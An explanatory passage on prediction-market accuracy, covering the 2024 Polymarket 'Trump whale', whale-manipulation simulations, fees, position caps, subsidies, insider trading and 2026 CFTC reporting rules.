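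By then the trader had given the *Journal* an interview under the name Théo. "My intent is just making money," he said (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). A manipulator might say the same, so the trader's behavior is better evidence. He made many small purchases from several accounts to avoid raising the price, according to a *Journal* passage in Managerial Econ's *How the Trump Whale made money betting on prediction markets* (2024). Someone who wanted voters to see a high price would have no reason to keep it down. The Intrade trader, by contrast, had made huge offers that everyone could see. Still, several accounts could also help a manipulator by making one person's bets look like the opinion of many.

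Théo also paid the polling company YouGov to run a poll that asked people how their neighbors would vote. He thought the polls underestimated Trump because some of his supporters would not admit to pollsters how they planned to vote. He had noticed that Kamala Harris did worse in September polls that asked about neighbors' votes than in ones that asked people about their own, according to Quartz's *The Polymarket 'Trump Whale' made almost $50 million betting on the election*.

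A journalist writes on the Grey Swan Fraternity's website that Théo had bet 30 million dollars before this poll. After seeing the results at the end of October, he raised his stake to 80 million, using 11 accounts. The poll can therefore explain only why he added the last 50 million.

According to the same account, he sold nearly all his liquid assets to raise the money. A Kelly bettor who spends 80 percent of his wealth on 60-cent contracts must think they have a 92 percent chance of paying out. Unless Théo was about that confident, or had a lot of property he could not easily sell, he bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends. Overbetting would have given him more influence on the price than a Kelly bettor with the same wealth and belief would have had.

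Trump won, and estimates of Théo's profit rose as people found more of his accounts. Fortune (2024) reported a profit of about $40 million from four accounts. The Block reported that the research firm Chainalysis then linked nine accounts to him, with a combined profit of nearly $79 million. The Daily Beast put the figure at up to $85 million.

### Was he informed or lucky?

Théo's research fits Siemroth's theory that people with more at stake learn more. But his winning bets are weak evidence that he knew something, as Astral Codex Ten's essay argues. Just before the election, Polymarket gave Trump about a 60 percent chance and Metaculus about 50. After Trump won, someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should have put the chance that Polymarket was right at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.50), or about 55 percent. The same calculation lowers the essay's initial 90 percent confidence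 that Metaculus was closer to the truth to 88 percent.

The same reasoning applies to Théo. Suppose he was either informed, in which case Trump had a 90 percent chance of winning, or mistaken, in which case the chance was 50 percent. If both possibilities seemed equally likely before the election, Trump's victory raises the probability that Théo was informed from 50 to 64 percent.

He also correctly predicted that Trump would win the popular vote, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. These more specific predictions strengthen the case for him, but they are far from independent, since a single polling error that underestimated Trump everywhere could explain why all of them were right. Asking the neighbor question in many elections, including ones that Democrats win, would test his method better than his profit does.

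The essay estimates that Polymarket's price would have been about 54 cents without Théo, and objects that Trump's true chance shouldn't depend on how one man spends his money. That is right, but the objection applies to every trader whose money affects a price. The market gives more weight to people who bet more, which works only if they tend to know more. The essay's stronger point is that many intelligent people had equally plausible arguments for either candidate before the election, so there was little reason to give Théo's argument so much weight.

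If Trump contracts would have traded at 54 cents without Théo, he improved Polymarket's Brier score on the election from 0.21 to 0.16. If Trump had lost, Théo would have worsened it from 0.29 to 0.36.

Other traders had plenty of wealth in total but were willing to bet very little of it. According to the essay, someone with $1 million who thought Trump's chance was 50 percent should have bet about $166,000 against him under the Kelly criterion. Its author thought $2,000 was more realistic. At $2,000 each, it would take more than 80 such people to have as much influence as one who followed the Kelly criterion, and it would have taken at least 15,000 to match Théo's bets.

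### A large trader in a simulated market

Simulations can show how far a large trader moves the price when the right answer is known. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 ordinary traders, who received noisy but unbiased information about an election, and one "whale", who had much more money and always overestimated the right price by 10 points. They find that the long-run error is

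Error in the price = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

This formula is the same wealth-weighted mean, applied to a market in which everyone else is right on average. A whale with 40 percent of the money raises the price by 4 points. The formula also gives a rough estimate of Théo's influence on the price. If he thought Trump had an 84 percent chance and the other traders averaged 54 percent, he would have needed a fifth of the money to raise the price to 60 cents.

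Smart and colleagues conclude that a whale needs about 40 percent of the money to cause a meaningful error. In their market, that is 67 times as much as the average trader has. But the formula has no threshold, since a whale with 10 percent of the money still moves the price by 1 point. The 40 percent figure probably reflects how noisy the simulated prices were. Without a whale, prices were typically off by 7 to 30 points across the settings they tested, so a small push would have been hard to notice.

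Whales have more influence when other traders are slow to change their minds, and when they follow the price, which Smart and colleagues call herding. The table shows what their equations imply for a whale who has 30 percent of the money and is wrong by 10 points.

| How much ordinary traders follow the price | How much of the rest of their belief is old opinion | Long-run error in the price |
|---|---|---|
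| Not at all | Any share below 100% | 3 points |
| Half | 30% | 5.1 points |
| Half | 90% | 8.2 points |
| Completely | None | 10 points |

When traders ignore the price, slow learning makes an error last longer but does not make it larger in the long run. When they give the price some weight, they absorb some of the whale's mistake into their own beliefs and bet less against it. Traders who follow the price completely add no information, so the whale's opinion becomes the forecast. In the simulations, complete herding also made the price swing back and forth, while moderate herding had little effect on how quickly the price recovered from a shock.

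The simulation cannot show whether rich traders usually help or harm a forecast, because its whale is designed to be wrong. It also gives ordinary traders unusually good information, since they receive repeated readings of the true state of the election. Real traders depend on polls, which can all be wrong in the same direction. If Théo was right about the polls, he was correcting an error that other traders shared.

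Smart and colleagues also found that well-informed traders made more money when they could bet against a whale. In a real market, those profits could attract new traders who would push the price back. The simulation has a fixed number of traders, so it does not show how much new money would arrive or how soon.

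## What stops profit-seeking traders from correcting a wrong price, and which rules help?

Traders will put new money into correcting a wrong price only if they expect to earn more than the correction costs them. Some ordinary costs can keep a price wrong by several points even when every trader knows it is wrong.

### Money that could be earning interest

Suppose a contract on an impossible event costs 3 cents and settles in a year. A trader can buy No at 97 cents and is certain to get a dollar, a return of 3.1 percent. If banks pay 4 percent, a trader who only wants money will choose the bank. Buying No earns more than the bank only if No costs less than 1/1.04 dollars, or 96.2 cents, so a contract on an impossible event can stay at a price of up to 3.8 cents. The limit is 14.5 cents with four years until settlement and 0.3 cents with a month.

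Lost interest also lets wrong prices last near 50 cents. If an event has a 50 percent chance, a risk-neutral trader will buy either Yes or No only below 48.1 cents, so any Yes price from 48.1 to 51.9 cents can last. This range is 3.8 cents wide whatever the true chance. For an unlikely event, almost all of it lies above the true chance, so lost interest can make long shots too expensive even if traders agree on their chances.

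A trader who buys No at 97 cents and sells it at 99 a month later makes about 2 percent, much more than a bank deposit would earn in that time. But the trader can only do this if someone else corrects the price.

### Fees

Commissions on Tradesports were low enough that traders had a reason to correct an error of one percentage point, as Tetlock (2008) points out in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*. Contracts paid 10 dollars, so such an error was worth 10 cents, while buying a contract and later closing the position cost at most 8 cents in commissions.

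PredictIt charged much more. For years it took 10 percent of profits and 5 percent of withdrawals. Someone who deposited 97 dollars and bought 100 No contracts on an impossible event would have had 99.70 dollars after the first fee and 94.72 dollars after the second, losing 2.28 dollars even though the bet won. For a customer who deposited money just for this bet, it was profitable only if the Yes price was above 5.5 cents, or above 9.5 cents if the money could have earned 4 percent elsewhere over a year. Customers who made many bets before withdrawing could spread the second fee across them.

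PredictIt's fees are high enough that a person could be certain a price was 5 points too high and have no profitable way to act on it. *Limits of Current US Prediction Markets (PredictIt Case Study)* uses the site to answer the common argument that a price must be right because anyone who knew better would already have made money from it.

A fee on profits also falls mostly on the people who correct errors. If a Yes contract costs 80 cents and the true chance is 60 percent, a skeptic who buys No at 20 cents has a 40 percent chance of an 80-cent profit, so a 10 percent fee costs the skeptic 3.2 cents on average. A supporter who buys Yes has a 60 percent chance of a 20-cent profit and pays 1.2 cents on average, whereas a flat commission would cost both traders the same.

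Cutting these costs helps correction more than distortion. A loyal supporter who overpays by 20 cents will hardly notice a 2-cent fee, but the same fee takes two thirds of the profit from correcting a 3-cent error. Paying interest on deposits has a similar effect. If an exchange paid 3 percent on money in open bets while banks paid 4, the highest price that a bet on an impossible event could keep for a year would fall from 3.8 cents to 1 cent. The highest price it could keep for four years would fall from 14.5 cents to 4.2. Manipulators would earn the interest too, but no more per dollar than the people betting against them.

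### Errors that get worse first

After a trader bets against a wrong price, the price may move even further from the truth. Suppose a skeptic with 1,000 dollars knows that a Yes contract priced at 70 cents is worth 60 cents. Spending all the money on No contracts at 30 cents buys 3,333 of them, which will pay 1,333 dollars on average. If enthusiastic supporters then push the Yes price to 80 cents, the No contracts would sell for only 667 dollars. A skeptic who needs the money has to sell at a loss, which pushes the Yes price even higher.

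A skeptic who can hold the bet until the result is safer, because the exchange collects the whole stake at the start and cannot ask for more. But waiting to bet might have been better. At a price of 80 cents, the 1,000 dollars would buy 5,000 No contracts, worth 2,000 dollars on average. If the price is about to either rise to 80 cents or fall to 60, a risk-neutral skeptic should wait whenever the chance of a rise is more than one in three. Well-informed traders can therefore have a good reason to delay correcting an error.

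### Too little to gain

In a thin market, the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers can be wider than the error in the price. If the best offer to buy is at 54 cents and the best offer to sell is at 66, most people would read the price as 60. A trader who knows the true chance is 65 percent cannot profit by paying 66. The trader could offer to buy at 61, but would have to wait for a seller, who may have seen fresher news. Even if 20 contracts were for sale at 60 cents, buying them all would earn only $1 on average.

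Traders can spot some wrong prices without knowing anything about the event. If a contract on something happening by June costs 40 cents, and one on the same thing happening by December costs 35, at least one price is wrong. A trader who buys No on June and Yes on December pays 95 cents and is sure to get at least a dollar. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (2026) searched Polymarket for cases like this. It identified 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts, then replayed the order books with a simulated trader who took every available opportunity. This trader earned a risk-free 3.5 percent a week after fees and the gaps between buying and selling prices.

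To collect a guaranteed profit, real traders would have to find the opportunity and make sure that both contracts define the event in the same way. The paper finds that the errors lasted longer, and fewer people traded on them, where related contracts were harder to find and the trades cost more to carry out.

### Knowledge or manipulation?

Suppose one large purchase raises a price from 50 to 60 cents. If the buyer is informed, the contract is worth 60 cents, and if not, it is still worth 50. A trader who thinks the two are equally likely values it at 55 cents and expects to gain 5 cents by betting against the buyer. If the chance that the buyer is informed is 80 percent, the expected gain is 2 cents, which a small fee can cancel. Uncertainty about whether a buyer is informed may be one reason prices on Manifold recovered slowly after researchers moved them at random.

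Trading records don't always show why someone made a bet. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a study of suspiciously well-timed bets described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, acknowledges that some of its patterns could be coincidences and that a winning trade could be a hedge against another position.

### Position limits

A low cap on bets makes it harder for a rich trader to manipulate a price. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *John Phillips and David Mason of Aristotle Discuss Political Prediction Markets*, Mason, whose company operated PredictIt, says he finds manipulation there hard to imagine. Each person could put only 850 dollars into a contract, and only 5,000 people could trade it. Trader B, who lost 6.9 million dollars on Intrade in 2012, would have needed more than 8,100 accounts to lose as much on a single PredictIt contract.

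But the same cap also limits anyone who wants to correct a price. If a contract costs 60 cents and is worth 70, a trader limited to 850 dollars can buy 1,416 contracts and expect to gain about 142 dollars. Spending 500 dollars on research would then lose money, however rich the trader is. And if 5,000 people already hold a contract, a newcomer who knows its price is wrong has to wait for one of them to leave.

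A cap in dollars also favors buyers of whichever side is cheaper, since they get more contracts for the same money. If everyone buys up to the cap, it takes nine skeptics to offset one supporter at a Yes price of 10 cents, while at 80 cents one skeptic can offset four supporters. Dollar caps are therefore most likely to stop traders from correcting the prices of long shots. A cap on the number of contracts, the same for Yes and No, would avoid this.

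Whether a cap on bets improves the forecast depends on whether the people it restrains know more than everyone else. In the earlier example, 99 traders with 100 dollars each put an event at 40 percent, one trader with 9,900 dollars puts it at 70 percent, and the price is 55 cents. If nobody could bet more than 100 dollars, the price would be about 41 cents. The cap would cut the error from 15 points to less than 1 if the small traders were right, but raise it to 29 points if the rich trader was right.

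We cannot separate the effect of caps from that of fees using results from capped markets. PredictIt scored worse than the other markets on the 2024 presidential race, but it also had unusually high fees. In 2016, its election contracts were chronically mispriced compared with Iowa's and offered large arbitrage profits. A low cap alone cannot explain that difference, because Iowa's cap was even lower. Economists call obstacles like these limits to arbitrage, and *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Zitzewitz 2026) studies them on PredictIt.

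### Paying for corrections

A sponsor who wants a good forecast can offer traders money to improve it. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(1/p), where b is the liquidity parameter the sponsor sets and p is the opening price of the outcome that happens.

In the earlier example, a contract costs 60 cents, and 500 dollars of research would show whether the true chance is 50 or 70 percent. If both answers are equally likely, a risk-neutral researcher expects to gain 0.021b by moving the price to the right one. The sponsor must therefore set b at about 23,800 to make the research worthwhile. The sponsor then loses 500 dollars on average, but could lose as much as 21,800 dollars if the market opened at 60 cents.

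The sponsor should close this market before the result becomes public. Otherwise, whoever sees the news first can push the price to zero or a dollar and collect the rest of the subsidy. That would raise the sponsor's average loss to about $16,000 without improving the forecast while it was still useful.

A subsidy rewards traders who correct a wrong price and makes it more expensive to distort one. If the true chance is 60 percent, a manipulator who wants to raise the price from 60 to 70 cents in this market has to spend 6,800 dollars and will lose about 540 on average. Whoever pushes the price back to 60 cents can expect to make the same 540 dollars, but has to put up about 3,700. A large subsidy therefore works best if some of the people who know the price is wrong have money to bet.

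The sponsor may not know how large a subsidy to offer. Prices in prediction markets once implied that searchers would very likely find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Erik Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz later wrote that these markets had no information to pool, because people in Iraq who knew about the weapons program were unlikely to be trading. Hanson replies in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch* that the information existed, but the markets offered too little for it. But a reader of the essay pointed out that a market with too small a subsidy can seem to work properly and still forecast badly.

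### When more trading does not help

If wrong prices last because there is little trading, prices should become more accurate as trading grows. Tetlock tested this on the Tradesports exchange, where his program recorded prices and offers about every 30 minutes from March 2003 to October 2006. He studied contracts that settled within a day, such as those on whether the Yankees would win a baseball game or the Dow Jones index would close at least 50 points higher. He measured liquidity, meaning how cheaply people could trade large amounts, by the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, the number of contracts on offer near the price, and the amount of trading so far.

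Prices of liquid contracts were no better calibrated than those of illiquid ones. They also had poorer resolution, meaning they separated likely events from unlikely ones less well.

Tetlock attributes this to the many people who post offers without thinking about who might accept them. If 500 Yes contracts are for sale at 60 cents when news makes them worth 80, informed traders have to buy all 500, for 300 dollars, before the price can rise. If they have only 120 dollars, they buy 200 and the price stays at 60 cents. The market makers in Kyle's model would raise the price as soon as the orders came in. Careless offers let informed traders profit but keep the price from moving while they buy, as Trader B's enormous offers did on Intrade.

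Two findings support this explanation. People who posted offers lost money, on average, on those that other traders accepted while an event was producing news. They also tended to offer to buy contracts priced at 40 percent or less and to sell those priced at 60 percent or more, which would help keep long shots too expensive and favorites too cheap.

Tetlock's result is a good reason not to treat heavy trading as a sign of accuracy, but it does not show that an almost empty market is as good as a busy one. He left out observations with less than $100 of trading or a gap of more than 10 points between buy and sell offers, so he compared busy markets with moderately quiet ones. Popular events may also attract careless traders for reasons unrelated to liquidity. The contracts lasted only a day and mostly concerned sports, so interest costs and political loyalty hardly mattered.

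### Showing who holds what

Disclosing large positions would help other traders decide whether to follow a purchase or bet against it. If the buyer who raised the price from 50 to 60 cents turns out to be a campaign with no private polls, a skeptic can confidently value the contract at 50 cents instead of 55. The expected gain from correcting the price then doubles from 5 cents to 10.

Traders who have paid for research can lose money when an exchange reveals their positions. A trader who has spent 500 dollars to learn that a 60-cent contract is worth 70 cents has to buy 5,000 contracts at that price to break even. If the exchange reveals the position after the first 1,000, and others copy it until the price reaches 70 cents, the trader has made 100 dollars on the contracts and lost 400 overall. Théo used several accounts in 2024 partly to avoid moving the price against himself. An exchange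 could reduce this problem by publishing large traders' connections to the event but not their positions, since others most need to know about those connections to recognize a manipulator.

### Keeping interested traders out

Banning people with a stake in an event from trading on it would stop candidates from buying their own contracts to look strong, but it would also exclude the people who know most, such as the vaccine company in Chen and colleagues' example.

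Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a contract is worth 60 cents on public evidence, one trader in ten already knows the result, and the rest buy or sell at random. Insiders will buy only if the event is going to happen, so an offer to sell must be at 64.7 cents to break even. An offer to buy breaks even at 55.1 cents. The gap is almost 10 cents, compared with 1 cent if one trader in a hundred is an insider.

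Insider trading does not make the forecast worse as long as people keep trading, because insiders' orders push the price toward the truth. But ordinary traders may leave, and then insiders have nobody to bet against. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought markets on Supreme Court nominees routinely failed for this reason, and concluded that exchanges should prohibit insider trading. Hanson answers that a sponsor can take the losing side. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, Hanson considers trading by insiders the whole point of a prediction market.

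The argument for banning insiders is strongest when their knowledge would not improve any decision. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say. The money came from other traders, and anyone watching the price could learn only which words the president was about to say. A ban on people who can decide the result is also easy to defend, since they can profit by changing the event instead of predicting it.

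### The rules in December 2026

US law sets no single cap on positions in event contracts. The Commodity Exchange Act requires each registered exchange to adopt position limits, or levels above which it may question a trader, where these are necessary to reduce the threat of manipulation. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licensed Kalshi in 2020, it did not impose the low caps that applied to Iowa and PredictIt. Kalshi's limits vary by contract and can reach millions of dollars.

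Against insider trading, the CFTC relies on section 6(c)(1) of the Act and its own Rule 180.1, which it interprets as prohibiting trades based on misappropriated information that is important and not public, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026). The law firm Katten cites a February 25, 2026 CFTC advisory on the agency's enforcement authority in these markets and an April 23 charge against a US service member over contracts related to Nicolás Maduro.

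*Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes the first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market, against an Army master sergeant who allegedly traded on classified information about a coming military operation. The authorities then pursued a Google engineer who had made about 1.2 million dollars trading on the company's unreleased search rankings. By August, Congress had at least eight bills, most of which would apply some version of the insider-trading rules for shares. Macey and Enriques argue that the case for strict insider-trading rules in the stock market does not automatically apply to prediction markets.

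A rule against trading on misappropriated information may not stop a campaign from trading on a poll it paid for, and it does not cover supporters who overpay out of loyalty. A campaign that bought contracts to create a false price could violate the Act's separate ban on manipulation, but the CFTC would have to show that this was the campaign's purpose.

Regulators will soon have more evidence about that. On November 23, 2026, the CFTC issued a final rule on reporting by exchanges (Gayed 2026, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*). Exchanges will have to publish the time, size and price of every trade, and report how they settled each contract and what source they used. They will also have to submit a daily file with each trader's name, occupation and employer, and the name of anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10 percent financial interest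 in it.

The first requirements of the CFTC's reporting rule for event contracts apply from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Reports on traders' positions will follow no earlier than July 26, and the identity files about a year after the rule's publication. The CFTC originally proposed a default reporting level of 25 contracts (FindKnowDo, *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*), which at a dollar a contract would cover far more than the largest traders.

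These files should make it easier to catch a manipulator afterwards and may deter some from trying. They will not help a trader decide whether to bet against a suspicious price, because the public will see the trades but not the names. They also will not cover people who trade anonymously on Polymarket's overseas site. Kalshi's price closely followed Polymarket's in 2024, so a manipulator might be able to move the overseas price and let other traders carry the error into the American market.
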